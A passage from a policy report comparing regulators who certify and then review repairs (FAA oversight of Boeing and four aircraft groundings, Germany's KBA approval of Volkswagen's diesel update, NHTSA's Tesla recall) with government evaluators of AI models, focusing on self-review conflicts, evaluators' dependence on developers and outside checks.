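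None of these reforms changed who pays the engineers who sign off on designs. In Gujarat, changing who paid pollution auditors was part of a package of reforms that made them more accurate. Doing the same in aviation would be hard, because the FAA wants engineers who know Boeing's designs from working there, and engineers on a central payroll would gradually lose that knowledge.

### Boeing's authority in 2025 and 2026

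The FAA left Boeing's authorisation in place but took back one task, issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787, a larger airliner with production problems. In May 2022 it renewed the authorisation for three years instead of the usual five. The official responsible, Ian Won, wrote that he wanted to see improvements in several areas first, including less interference with unit members and more independence for them.

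In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw Boeing asked their superiors to let the company issue the certificates again, because they thought quality was steadily improving. The inspector general later found that FAA data showed quality declining. In January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Cantwell saw this as evidence that the FAA had been about to return the authority too soon. Her letter quotes the inspector general as describing "an expected increase" in problems per inspection, so the officials may have had an explanation for the trend. Even so, they cited improvement when their own data showed a decline, which is what one would fear from supervisors who have worked with a company for years.

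The inspector general recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria before returning the task to Boeing, and the FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. In May, the FAA renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for another three years. On 26 September, it announced that it and Boeing would issue airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025).

This arrangement resembles the rotation of bank examiners because two reviewers took turns judging the same factories' output. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. From 20 July it let Boeing issue them for every MAX and 787. If Boeing's inspectors had been overlooking defects, we would expect fewer findings in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates, so the result is better evidence than the officials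 had in 2023.

The comparison has limits, however, because Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had good reason to be careful. The agency's announcement gave no figures, so it is unclear how large a difference it would still have called comparable. There was also considerable pressure to find agreement. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Boeing was increasing MAX production at the time. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson that the aim was "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process" without softening the requirements.

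The comparison also covers only whether factories build aircraft to the approved design. The MAX crashes involved a flaw in the design itself, so even correctly built aircraft had it. Eight months of good production results are therefore weak evidence of whether Boeing's unit would now tell the FAA about a design flaw like the one in MCAS.

### The case for delegation

Replacing Boeing's unit with government staff would mean expanding a 45-person office more than thirtyfold. The FAA would have to recruit many of the new engineers from Boeing, so their independence could also be questioned. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate, because manufacturers have specialists whom a government could not afford or keep busy. Delegation can also improve safety if the regulator uses the time it saves well. The FAA made this argument in 2026, saying its inspectors could now look for problems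 earlier in production instead of signing forms at the end.

Defenders can also point to a strong safety record. In October 2019, Hart wrote that US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. Worldwide, the five-year average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. A system that regularly approved dangerous designs would be very unlikely to produce such figures.

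But the safety record depends on much more than certification. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent accidents, and good ones can make up for a weak design. Nearly every major authority delegates, so there is no obvious group of countries to compare with. The American figure also leaves out the two MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. The record is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but weak evidence that Boeing's employees should have been approving the MCAS safety documents.

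### AI developers and government evaluators

Congress authorised the FAA to let private individuals act on its behalf, and the signature of a member of a manufacturer's delegated unit counts as the agency's finding. Nobody has given any AI developer this power. Anthropic's engineers tested the Fable 5 filter, but their results did not count as the government's.

Government evaluators of AI models resemble the FAA in how much they depend on the developer. Anthropic promised computing capacity for government testing, and OpenAI kept experts in Washington during the review of GPT-5.6. The testers needed this help, and such help is often sensible because the people who built a filter know where it might fail. But a developer that provides the computing power can influence how many attacks the testers can run. If it also supplies and explains test results, the testers may spend their limited time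 on risks the developer already knows about, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing to identify what was new.

AI testers have one advantage over the FAA's certification engineers because they can attack a model directly and see how it responds, even if its documentation is poor. But the FAA also flew the MAX, and the engineers making the findings did not learn what its flight-test staff knew. So many offices were involved in June 2026 that a warning from the AI testers could have been lost just as easily.

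In both fields, an evaluation can also become outdated when the product changes. Boeing expanded MCAS without updating documents that the FAA already had. An AI developer can alter a model or its filters within hours of a test, and the evaluators' verdict would then apply to a version that nobody uses. The evaluators would need to know about each significant change, but the developer would usually decide which changes were significant.

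Dependence of this kind mostly makes evaluators lenient, so it would not explain why a department kept a harmless model off the market. Formal delegation also has protections that informal delegation lacks. The FAA approves new members of Boeing's unit, audits their work and can fine the company for pressuring them. An Anthropic or OpenAI engineer who prepares evidence for CAISI has no comparable role under federal law. If her manager asks her to leave out a bad result, she has no duty to the government that she can cite as a reason to refuse.

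## How the US aviation regulator grounds aircraft and clears them to fly again

The FAA can ground an aircraft that proves dangerous, and it then decides whether the manufacturer's repair is good enough. Its record is the closest long-running parallel to the Commerce Department's double role in June 2026. Unlike the Commerce Department, the FAA had already certified each design before grounding the aircraft, so a grounding casts doubt on the agency's own certificate. A desire to defend its earlier decisions could therefore make the FAA slow to ground an aircraft as well as slow to release it.

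The agency can suspend a type certificate, as it did for the DC-10 in 1979, or prohibit flights by emergency order, as it did for the 737 MAX in 2019. It can also issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to make specified inspections or changes, sometimes before the next flight. It used directives to ground the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the 737-9, a version of the MAX, in 2024.

The table counts the days from the FAA's order to the act that let the first repaired or inspected aircraft fly.

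| | DC-10 (1979) | 787 (2013) | 737 MAX (2019–2020) | 737-9 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An engine tore off at take-off; 273 people died | Two batteries failed within nine days; nobody died | Two crashes; 346 people died | A panel blew out in flight; nobody died |
| Days grounded | 37 | 100 | 616 | 18 |
| Who judged the remedy | FAA specialists from headquarters and the regions | FAA certification staff | FAA engineers, inspectors and pilots | FAA staff approved the inspection method; airlines inspected |
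| Outside reviewers before the return | No formal panel | No formal panel | An advisory board, foreign regulators and airline pilots | No formal panel |
| What the FAA published by the return | The suspension order and new inspection rules | Announcements and a directive describing the fix | A detailed review and a draft training report, but few of the technical documents | The emergency directive |
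| What happened later | The FAA proposed a further change 17 days after the return | Another battery failed in 2014 | Airlines parked about 100 aircraft in April 2021 over a different electrical fault | A design change was still awaiting certification in May 2025 |

### The DC-10 and an inquiry into the FAA's own certificate

On 25 May 1979 the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 tore away from the wing as the plane took off from Chicago. All 271 people aboard and two on the ground died, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. Mechanics had cracked the pylon, which holds the engine to the wing, while using a forklift to refit the engine and pylon as one piece.

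Over the next ten days the FAA ordered inspections and twice widened them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, urged it to do more. The NTSB's letter of 4 June, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979), confirmed advice its staff had given by telephone two days earlier, after American Airlines found damage on two other aircraft. The FAA widened its directive the same day.

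The FAA at first opposed a grounding, and a passengers' association went to court to get one. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* accused the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, of wavering for twelve days before suspending the type certificate on 6 June. In his order, which the NTSB (1979) reprinted in its accident report, Bond gave two reasons: inspectors kept finding cracks in pylon mountings, and an FAA audit of its own certification data suggested that the pylon might never have met the rules.

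The FAA then asked four teams of its own specialists to examine the aircraft, the manufacturer's maintenance instructions and the adequacy of the FAA's certification procedures. Some specialists came from headquarters and other regions, but one group came from the Western Region's engineering division, which approved design changes to the DC-10. On 13 July Bond found that the aircraft met the certification rules in the matters his staff had investigated, and he lifted the suspension. New directives required repeated inspections of the pylons and prohibited flights by any aircraft on which mechanics had installed the engine and pylon as a single unit.

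The NTSB largely agreed with the FAA on this point, which matters because an agency that clears its own certificate invites suspicion. In December it found that the original assessment of fatigue damage had met the requirements of the time. But nobody certifying the DC-10 had considered what else would fail if a pylon came off. In Chicago, the loss of the engine cut power to the stall warning, and the aircraft had only one stick shaker, the motor that rattles the control column when the wings are about to stall. The crew followed the standard procedure for a failed engine and slowed to a speed at which the damaged wing could not fly.

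The FAA ordered some changes to the stall warning on the day it lifted the suspension. It did not propose a second stick shaker and fully duplicated computers until 30 July, 17 days after the aircraft resumed flying, and its proposal gave airlines 1,500 flight hours to install them. The NTSB opened its public hearing that day and later endorsed the proposal. Releasing the aircraft before the repair was complete may have been reasonable, since the inspections made another lost pylon unlikely. But one would also expect an agency to do this under pressure, and airlines were losing an estimated $5 million a day.

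Bond's finding covered only what his teams had examined. In 1989 a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, after its tail engine broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems. That accident exposed another weakness in the design, but it doesn't show that the FAA misjudged the pylon repair.

### Clearing the 787 without knowing the cause

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Both airlines stopped flying the 787, and later that day the FAA prohibited further flights until operators had modified the battery system using a method approved by the manager of its Seattle certification office.

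The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes how the FAA accepted a remedy without a known root cause. Investigators established that one cell had short-circuited internally and overheated, and that the heat had spread to its neighbours. The fire had destroyed the evidence of why the cell shorted, and laboratory tests could not supply it. Boeing therefore proposed three layers of protection that did not depend on the answer:

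- Changes to the cells, the charger and the factory's checks made a single failure less likely.
- Insulation between the cells made it harder for one failure to spread.
- A sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside kept heat and smoke away from the rest of the aircraft if the whole battery failed anyway.

The FAA approved the test plan on 12 March and the finished modification on 19 April, and its new directive took effect on 26 April. The approach makes sense for a fault that investigators can't trace, because the third layer protects the aircraft whatever starts the fire. But the tests must reproduce the worst that a battery can do, and Boeing's earlier tests did not.

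During the original certification, Boeing had calculated that a cell would vent smoke about once in 10 million flight hours. It based this estimate on some 14,000 industrial cells that had never failed, without analysing whether those cells worked in similar conditions. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by the time the two batteries failed. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

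Boeing also relied on a test in which the battery's maker drove a nail through one cell to short-circuit it. The neighbouring cells heated up but didn't vent, and Boeing concluded that a short circuit would not spread. The NTSB objected that this was a single test, on a battery that differed from the final design, and that nobody had tested the battery under the most severe conditions it could meet in service. AIN's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013) reported that the board's chair, Deborah Hersman, had already criticised the certification assumptions in public while the aircraft was grounded.

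Two reviews of the original certification reached very different conclusions. In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing found that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways of catching problems. Eight months later the NTSB's probable cause finding, summarised in its *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, blamed Boeing for failing to design against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for failing to notice. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because the joint team looked at the whole aircraft while the NTSB concentrated on one component, but the more favourable one came from the two organisations that had made the mistake.

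The NTSB was less critical of the repair. In May 2014 it recommended that manufacturers force a cell to overheat inside an installed battery and show that nothing dangerous escapes, and it noted that Boeing's account of its tests on the redesigned battery was consistent with this. The FAA and Boeing had therefore corrected the testing before the NTSB put its recommendation in writing, though Hersman's public criticism may have contributed to the change.

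A battery failure soon tested the repair. *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013*, an account of the Boston fire, notes that the main battery of a Japan Airlines 787 failed on 14 January 2014 while the aircraft was parked at a gate. Boeing said at the time that one of the eight cells appeared to have vented and that its improvements seemed to have worked as designed. If so, the first layer did not prevent the failure, but the second stopped it from spreading. The event was less of a test of the steel enclosure, which Boeing had designed for the failure of all eight cells at once.

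### The 737 MAX, step by step

The FAA's most serious delay in grounding the MAX came after the first crash, in October 2018, when it told pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure and left the aircraft flying. The House committee later reported that an FAA analysis that December had estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. FAA officials said they had waited for satellite data and wreckage that linked the two crashes. That is a reasonable explanation, but a regulator reluctant to question its own decision to certify the aircraft could give the same one.

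The FAA (2020) published a long account of the repair on the day it lifted the order. Boeing had begun with changes to MCAS, the software that had pushed the nose down in both crashes:

- MCAS now uses both of the aircraft's angle sensors and ignores their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can act only once each time the nose rises too far.
- It can no longer move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it with the control column.

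The work then spread to parts of the aircraft that had not contributed to the crashes. Boeing and FAA engineers found an extremely unlikely computer fault that would also have required pilots to respond quickly, so Boeing made the two flight control computers monitor each other. Boeing also separated some wiring that did not comply with FAA rules. The FAA now required that safety not depend on how fast the crew completed a checklist after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. This removed the need for the earlier assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

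FAA staff made every compliance finding on the new MCAS software and delegated none to Boeing's unit. More than 40 people spent over 60,000 hours on the review. However, nearly all the test data came from Boeing. FAA staff analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests and ran only about 50 hours of their own flight and simulator tests.

The simulator trials addressed a weakness in the first certification, which had relied on assumptions about how pilots behave. Boeing and the FAA tested two-person crews, including pilots of varying experience from American and foreign airlines, in an engineering simulator. They also built a mock-up of the manual trim wheels to test whether pilots were strong enough to turn them. A joint board of regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union then tried the new procedures and training with airline crews at Gatwick Airport in London.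 The board finished on 22 September 2020 and found the training acceptable.

The public could comment at two points. In August the FAA (2020) released a preliminary version of its review and a proposed directive on the design changes. In October it posted the draft training report. Comments on that draft closed on 2 November, and the FAA published the final version 16 days later, on the day it cleared the aircraft. This left little time to make substantial changes in response to comments.

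The FAA also set up a Technical Advisory Board of experts who had taken no part in the MAX's first certification. Several came from other government agencies. The FAA says that it and Boeing adopted the board's recommendations. The members had no earlier approval to defend, which removed the most direct self-review threat. But the FAA commissioned the board and could have ignored its advice.

Steve Dickson, the FAA administrator who lifted the order on 18 November 2020, had taken office in August 2019, so he had signed neither the certificate nor the grounding. The decision therefore fell to someone new, as Staw and Ross recommended, but only because the post happened to change hands. Dickson flew the aircraft himself in September 2020 and said he was "100% comfortable" with his family flying on it, according to FlightGlobal's *Questions remain after the Boeing 737 Max's ungrounding*. This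 reassured passengers, but it also gave him a public position to defend if new doubts arose.

After the FAA cleared the 737 MAX, airlines still had to install the new software, separate the wires, test the sensors and retrain their pilots before flying it again. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) states that FAA inspectors would check each newly built MAX in person and approve every US airline's training programme. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) notes that the grounding was the longest of any jetliner in US history.

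### Foreign regulators as a second check

Under international aviation rules, each country decides whether aircraft on its own register may fly. Other regulators usually rely heavily on the FAA's approval of an American design, but after the MAX crashes several insisted on reviewing the repair themselves. European and Canadian pilots flew their own tests in late summer 2020.

Brazil lifted its ban on the MAX a week after the FAA. Canada and the European Union waited until late January 2021 and set conditions beyond the FAA's. In each crash, a faulty sensor had kept the stick shaker vibrating while the pilots struggled with the controls. The European and Canadian regulators therefore allowed pilots to disable a stick shaker that had gone off by mistake. The Europeans also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision approaches, and Boeing agreed to develop a further safeguard against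 bad sensor readings. Canada added its own training requirements. China set out its conditions in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume MAX passenger flights until January 2023.

A second reviewer can reveal a judgement that passengers would otherwise not know about, as happened with the stick shaker. American, European and Canadian officials knew about the same distraction and had the same evidence, but disagreed about what to do. The FAA's choice was not necessarily wrong, because a crew that disables the warning will not have it if a real stall follows.

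The foreign reviews were numerous but not fully independent, because all the regulators used the same Boeing data and an error in it could have misled them all. Some regulators also had their own reasons to be strict or slow. The European Union is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States.

A foreign regulator can keep an aircraft out of its own airspace after the FAA clears it, but it cannot make the FAA clear one sooner. In terms of the earlier economic model, a foreign regulator can correct, within its own borders, an agency that is too lenient but not one that is too strict.

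### The evidence that the FAA withheld

Regulators and the advisory board saw the technical case for the MAX repair, but the public saw very little of it. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued the FAA in 2019. The FAA found more than 100 relevant documents and withheld or redacted most of them under the act's Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information the government obtains from outsiders.

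The group said independent experts could not judge the repair without the documents. A federal trial court ruled in 2021 that the documents' importance to the public was irrelevant under the exemption, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). On appeal, three D.C. Circuit judges rejected all four of the group's arguments in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023).

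The group first argued that Boeing could not have expected secrecy, because the FAA's administrator had promised Congress transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The judges held that general promises of openness did not commit anyone to releasing particular documents.

The second argument concerned the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions. The judges allowed the FAA to withhold the comments because releasing them would have revealed Boeing's information. The agency released two comment documents with redactions and withheld two others entirely.

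Flyers Rights also argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become a kind of secret law. The judges disagreed because no rule required the FAA to accept the same methods for any other aircraft. They also found that the FAA had adequately explained why it could not release more of the text. A Boeing employee had testified that even a table of contents would give competitors a guide to how the company obtains certification.

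The judges ruled on the disclosure statute and had no reason to consider whether the repair was safe. Under their ruling, a regulator can clear an aircraft and keep much of its reasoning private, even the parts it wrote itself. A request for CAISI's assessment of Anthropic's filter could meet the same objection, because notes on how a filter fails would probably reveal how it works. Confidentiality still allows outside review, as the foreign regulators showed, but only by people to whom the government or the manufacturer gives access.

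### The 737-9 door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Alaska grounded its 737-9s that night, and the next day the FAA grounded all 171 aircraft with the same panel. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) found that Boeing had delivered the Alaska aircraft without the four bolts that keep the panel from sliding upwards.

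This was a fault in how Boeing had built one aircraft, not in the approved design, so the FAA could admit the danger without withdrawing its approval of the design. The remedy was also simple, because a mechanic can see whether a bolt is there.

Boeing helped write the inspection instructions. The FAA approved an initial version on 8 January, and a day later Boeing was revising it after comments from airlines. The FAA then asked for results from 40 aircraft before it approved a final version on 24 January. The FAA changed its position within days, which showed that an agency can correct an approval quickly when the facts are easy to check and few people have relied on it yet.

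Airlines found every bolt in place on every aircraft they inspected, so the order had grounded about 170 sound aircraft for 18 days, the same length of time that Fable 5 was offline. Few people called the order a mistake, because nobody could have known the result beforehand. An agency has less reason to fear looking hasty when the stop it orders is short and the test will give a clear answer.

Besides inspecting, the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production and sent more inspectors to the factories. Boeing and its supplier also designed a second set of restraints for the panel, with cords that leave a removed bolt hanging in view, which Boeing expected to fit to new aircraft in 2026. The 737-9 therefore returned to service more than two years before the design change meant to guard against the same factory error, and relied on inspections in the meantime.

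### Investigators who cannot ground an aircraft

The NTSB cannot ground or certify aircraft. Congress established it in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1974. It determines the probable cause of accidents, makes recommendations and evaluates how well other agencies perform. It does not decide who is legally at fault, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Because it approves neither certificates nor repairs, it can call either inadequate without contradicting itself.

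The NTSB used that freedom in three of the four cases. It listed weak FAA surveillance among the causes of the DC-10 crash. It also blamed the 787 fire on the FAA's certification and the missing door plug bolts on the FAA's oversight of Boeing. At the door plug hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said, "The FAA is the absolute last barrier of defense," as quoted in Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. In the fourth case, the MAX, Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations because the crashes happened there.

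These investigations took too long to serve as a check on each return to service. The NTSB finished its DC-10 report five months after the aircraft flew again. Its door-plug report came 17 months after the return to service, and its 787 report 19 months after. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, two years after the FAA cleared the MAX. Waiting for the reports would have kept the DC-10 on the ground for more than six months and the other three aircraft for well over a year, so the NTSB contributes through urgent letters and public hearings while it investigates.

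The FAA can also decline the NTSB's advice. After the 787 fire, the NTSB wanted independent experts to advise on certifying new technology. Broderick's *NTSB Targets Boeing Processes, FAA Oversight In Alaska 1282 Final Report* says that after the door-plug accident, the NTSB wanted the FAA to require the new restraints. The NTSB could publish its reasons and ask again, but it could not order either change.

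As in the model by Hiriart and colleagues, the prospect of a later investigation gives officials a reason to be careful, but only about clearing an aircraft to fly too soon. The NTSB investigates accidents, and keeping an aircraft grounded six months too long does not cause one. Airlines and manufacturers have to complain about such delays themselves.

### Why four cases give no rate of error

Outside review affected the DC-10 case mainly before the grounding, when the NTSB pressed for wider inspections. For the 787, it corrected the explanation of what went wrong and led to better guidance for later batteries, but little evidence suggests that it changed the repair. It had no visible effect on when the 737-9 returned to service. Only the MAX underwent extensive outside review before the FAA cleared it, and that review led to tested training, recommendations from an advisory board and extra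 conditions in other countries.

The outside reviewers may have added only a small part of the MAX's 20-month grounding. The MAX also needed the most redesign, and from March 2020 the pandemic sharply reduced air travel, so airlines had less reason to press for the aircraft's return.

No accident of the same kind is known to have followed any of the four repairs. That is reassuring, but even if half of all repairs failed, four in a row would succeed one time in 16. The cases are also too different to pool, since they span 45 years and the repairs range from checking bolts to rewriting flight software. All four cases ended in a return to service, so none can show whether the FAA has wrongly refused to clear an aircraft. Nobody knows what would have happened if the FAA had cleared one a month earlier.

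A list of groundings also leaves out aircraft that a regulator should have grounded but didn't, such as the MAX in November 2018. The FAA kept it in service for four more months, and 157 people died in the second crash.

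## Regulators that ordered and approved repairs to cars and a nuclear reactor

As far as anyone knows, the four repairs that the FAA approved have held. In Germany, two courts have found that the federal motor authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), approved a repair to Volkswagen's EA 189 diesel engine that broke the same rule as the original engine. Volkswagen had installed the engine in about eleven million vehicles worldwide.

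### Software that recognised the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, when fuel burns very hot with plenty of oxygen. The EA 189 engine limits them through exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds part of the exhaust back into the cylinders to lower the peak temperature. More recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides but increases soot, and it can also raise fuel consumption and make the engine run less smoothly. The Golf Plus, the model that reached the courts, had no other way of reducing nitrogen oxides, so it emitted more of them whenever the software cut recirculation.

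This account of the KBA's actions comes mainly from a judgment by the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht (2023), the administrative court for the region where the KBA has its headquarters. Volkswagen's original software contained the speed pattern of the official laboratory test. The engine always started with high recirculation, but once the driver departed from the test pattern, the software switched to low recirculation until the next start. The cars therefore passed in the laboratory, but some emitted several times the legal limit on the road. The KBA had approved the Golf Plus versions between 2008 and 2011. It said it had not known about the software, which Volkswagen had left out of its applications.

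American officials made the deception public in September 2015. On 15 October the KBA ruled that the test recognition was an unlawful "defeat device", the legal term for a feature that weakens emission controls in normal use. It ordered Volkswagen to remove the feature and prove that the cars complied with the law. The same order required Volkswagen to get the KBA's approval for each repair before installing it in customers' cars, so the agency that imposed the restriction would also certify the remedy.

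### How the KBA tested the update

The KBA's test plan went beyond the defect it had already found. Volkswagen had to disclose every remaining defeat device it considered lawful, with the conditions that triggered it and its effect on emissions. The KBA would then judge whether each one was legal and check its effects independently. Volkswagen supplied at least one test car for each group of technically similar vehicles, and the KBA picked others. Coverage was still uneven. The two cars the judgment names for the Golf Plus's group both had second-generation engines, although three of the five disputed versions had first-generation engines.

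Volkswagen's update removed the test recognition but reduced exhaust recirculation in cold weather, which is known as a thermal window. An internal KBA note from April 2016, written six days after Volkswagen applied for approval, recorded that the test car met the limits and that it had a thermal window at low temperatures. The KBA approved the update anyway on 20 June, certifying that it had found no unlawful defeat devices and that the remaining defeat devices were lawful.

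The KBA also tested a car on its own driving cycle. The car emitted 284 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre at 12°C, 264 at 10°C and 433 at 8°C, against a limit of 180. That limit applied to the laboratory test, so exceeding it elsewhere did not by itself break the law. The KBA concluded from these figures that the thermal window had an effect only below 10°C. But Germany's average temperature in 2018 was 10.4°C, so even if that is right, the weaker setting would be in use for much of the year.

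The testers found the feature and the KBA had to decide whether the law allowed it, so better testing would not have changed the result. Any decision would have affected more than one update, because thermal windows were common in diesel cars. Rejecting this one would have cast doubt on other vehicles on the road and left millions of Volkswagen owners waiting for a repair.

### An environmental group goes to court

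Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, challenged the approval. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the Schleswig court decided that the group had no right to sue under German law and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law gave it one. If the EU court had said no, hardly anyone with a reason to contest the approval could have done so, because Volkswagen itself had requested the approval.

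The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the group in case C-873/19. Countries may not deprive recognised environmental groups of every means of checking that officials follow EU environmental law, according to the court's *Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings* (2022). The judges also noted that the thermal window stopped recirculation below −9°C, ran it at 85% between −9°C and 11°C, and allowed the full rate only above 15°C.

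The judges had already held in July 2022 that an identical window was a defeat device. EU law allows such a device only if it prevents an immediate risk of engine damage serious enough to endanger people while driving, and if no other technical solution existed when the authority approved the vehicle. Even then, a device that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions is unlawful, because the exception would otherwise apply more often than the rule. The judges left the Schleswig court to apply this test to the Golf Plus.

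In February 2023 the Schleswig-Holstein administrative court annulled the approval for the Golf Plus, six years and eight months after the KBA had issued it. According to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*, the ruling covered the thermal window and two other features that changed recirculation, one in response to air pressure and the other after long idling. An appeal court upheld the ruling on the temperature and pressure features in September 2025. It said the KBA must promptly require Volkswagen to make the cars comply with the law, according to dpa-AFX's *OVG* (2025).

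The appeal court refused permission for a further appeal, and both Volkswagen and the KBA complained to the Federal Administrative Court about that refusal. Their complaints were still pending when Volkswagen published its report in March 2026, so the courts had not finally decided whether the repair was lawful, nearly ten years after the KBA approved it. In January 2024, the Schleswig court had extended its reasoning to other cars with the same engine, and Volkswagen and the KBA appealed against that judgment too.

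### A regulator defending its approval

By then the KBA had made several decisions about the same cars, most of which affected how an earlier one looked.

| Date | What the KBA did | Earlier KBA decision at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2011 | Approved the Golf Plus diesels | None |
| October 2015 | Ordered Volkswagen to remove the test recognition | The original approvals |
| June 2016 | Approved the software update | The recall order |
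| September 2020 | Left the approval in place after an objection | The approval of the update |
| 2023–2025 | Appealed, then sought a further appeal | The approval of the update |

The KBA could easily explain the first reversal by saying that Volkswagen had hidden the software. It had no such excuse for the thermal window, which its own staff had recorded before the approval. A self-review threat should be greatest in that situation, and the KBA has fought to keep its approval.

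The KBA may also sincerely believe it was right. It argues, as Volkswagen does, that the window protects the engine from damage that could endanger people in the car. Volkswagen calls the rule about devices that operate for most of the year a "new, unwritten criterion", and the Court of Justice did not state it until six years after the approval. From July 2023 to January 2024, the KBA applied that rule against three companies in Volkswagen's group, Audi, Porsche and Volkswagen itself, over thermal windows in some of their older diesels. All three have appealed. These decisions show that the KBA is not determined to defend every thermal window, though it is easier for a regulator to condemn a carmaker's original design than a repair it certified itself.

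A separate German agency might also have approved the update if it had read the law the same way. The outsiders who changed the result were a campaign group with a reason to look for faults and judges who could overrule the KBA. They resemble the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model more than they resemble a second neutral tester.

These outsiders needed the regulators' documents. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *DUH begrüßt Linie des Verwaltungsgerichts Schleswig* reports that the group asked for the KBA's recall and approval notices for more than 120 models, and that Mercedes sued to stop their release. The Schleswig court dismissed that suit on 27 November 2026. In contrast, American judges let the FAA withhold most of its technical documents on the 737 MAX repair.

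### Europe's answer to the diesel scandal

A carmaker can have a vehicle approved in any EU country and then sell it in all of them. Before the emissions scandal, critics said this gave national authorities a reason to be lenient, since a strict authority could lose business to those in other countries. The authorities had also missed software that was in cars on the road for years, until tests in the United States exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions.

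Since September 2020, Regulation 2018/858 has required each country to keep the role of the authority that approves vehicles strictly separate from that of the market surveillance authority, which checks vehicles already on sale. The two must work independently, but they may belong to the same organisation if each has its own structure and management.

Germany used that option by making the KBA both the approval authority and the market surveillance authority, as the Schleswig-Holstein Administrative Court notes. The same president represents the KBA in court, whichever of its two functions produced the disputed decision. Under GAO's auditing standards, this kind of internal separation would count for little.

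There is little evidence of how independently the side of the KBA that approves cars and the side that checks them afterwards work from day to day. Volkswagen's annual report says the KBA continuously tests the group's cars for problematic functions "as the type approval authority", although the regulation assigns checks after approval to the other side. The phrase may be a company lawyer's loose wording, but it does not suggest that Volkswagen notices much of a division. If the judgment on the Golf Plus becomes final, the KBA will also have to order a new remedy for cars that it spent years telling judges were lawful. Staff who did not work on the approval could handle that order, but they would still belong to the organisation that had just lost the case.

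The second change adds a reviewer outside the national system. The European Commission can now test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It issues no vehicle approvals, so it has none of its own to defend. Like the foreign regulators in the 737 MAX case, it is better placed to correct a national regulator that is too lenient than one that is too cautious.

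### Recalls without prior approval in the United States

American car safety law avoids much of this conflict by requiring less certification from the government. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale. Most recalls begin when a manufacturer reports a defect, sometimes under pressure from an investigation. The manufacturer chooses the remedy and can start installing it without waiting for NHTSA to judge it adequate. If problems continue, the agency can open a "recall query" into whether the remedy works and can order the company to do more.

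Tesla's Autopilot recall shows how this works for software. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there with Autopilot. The company disagreed with the agency's analysis but issued an update with stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

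In April 2024 NHTSA closed the original investigation, which had found at least 13 fatal crashes where foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. The agency opened a recall query at the same time because updated cars had also crashed and its own early tests had raised concerns. One part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA had not announced a result by autumn 2025.

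NHTSA questioned Tesla's update within about four months, whereas the KBA was still defending its approval after nine years. One reason may be that NHTSA had never certified the update, so admitting a weakness in it did not contradict an official finding. NHTSA had accepted the recall as an answer to its investigation, but that is a smaller commitment than a certificate.

Under this system, a weak remedy reaches the public before anyone outside the company has judged it. Owners may also think a recall notice means their car is now safe. If a query stays open for more than a year, drivers are left with the disputed remedy in the meantime, much as they would be during a slow court case.

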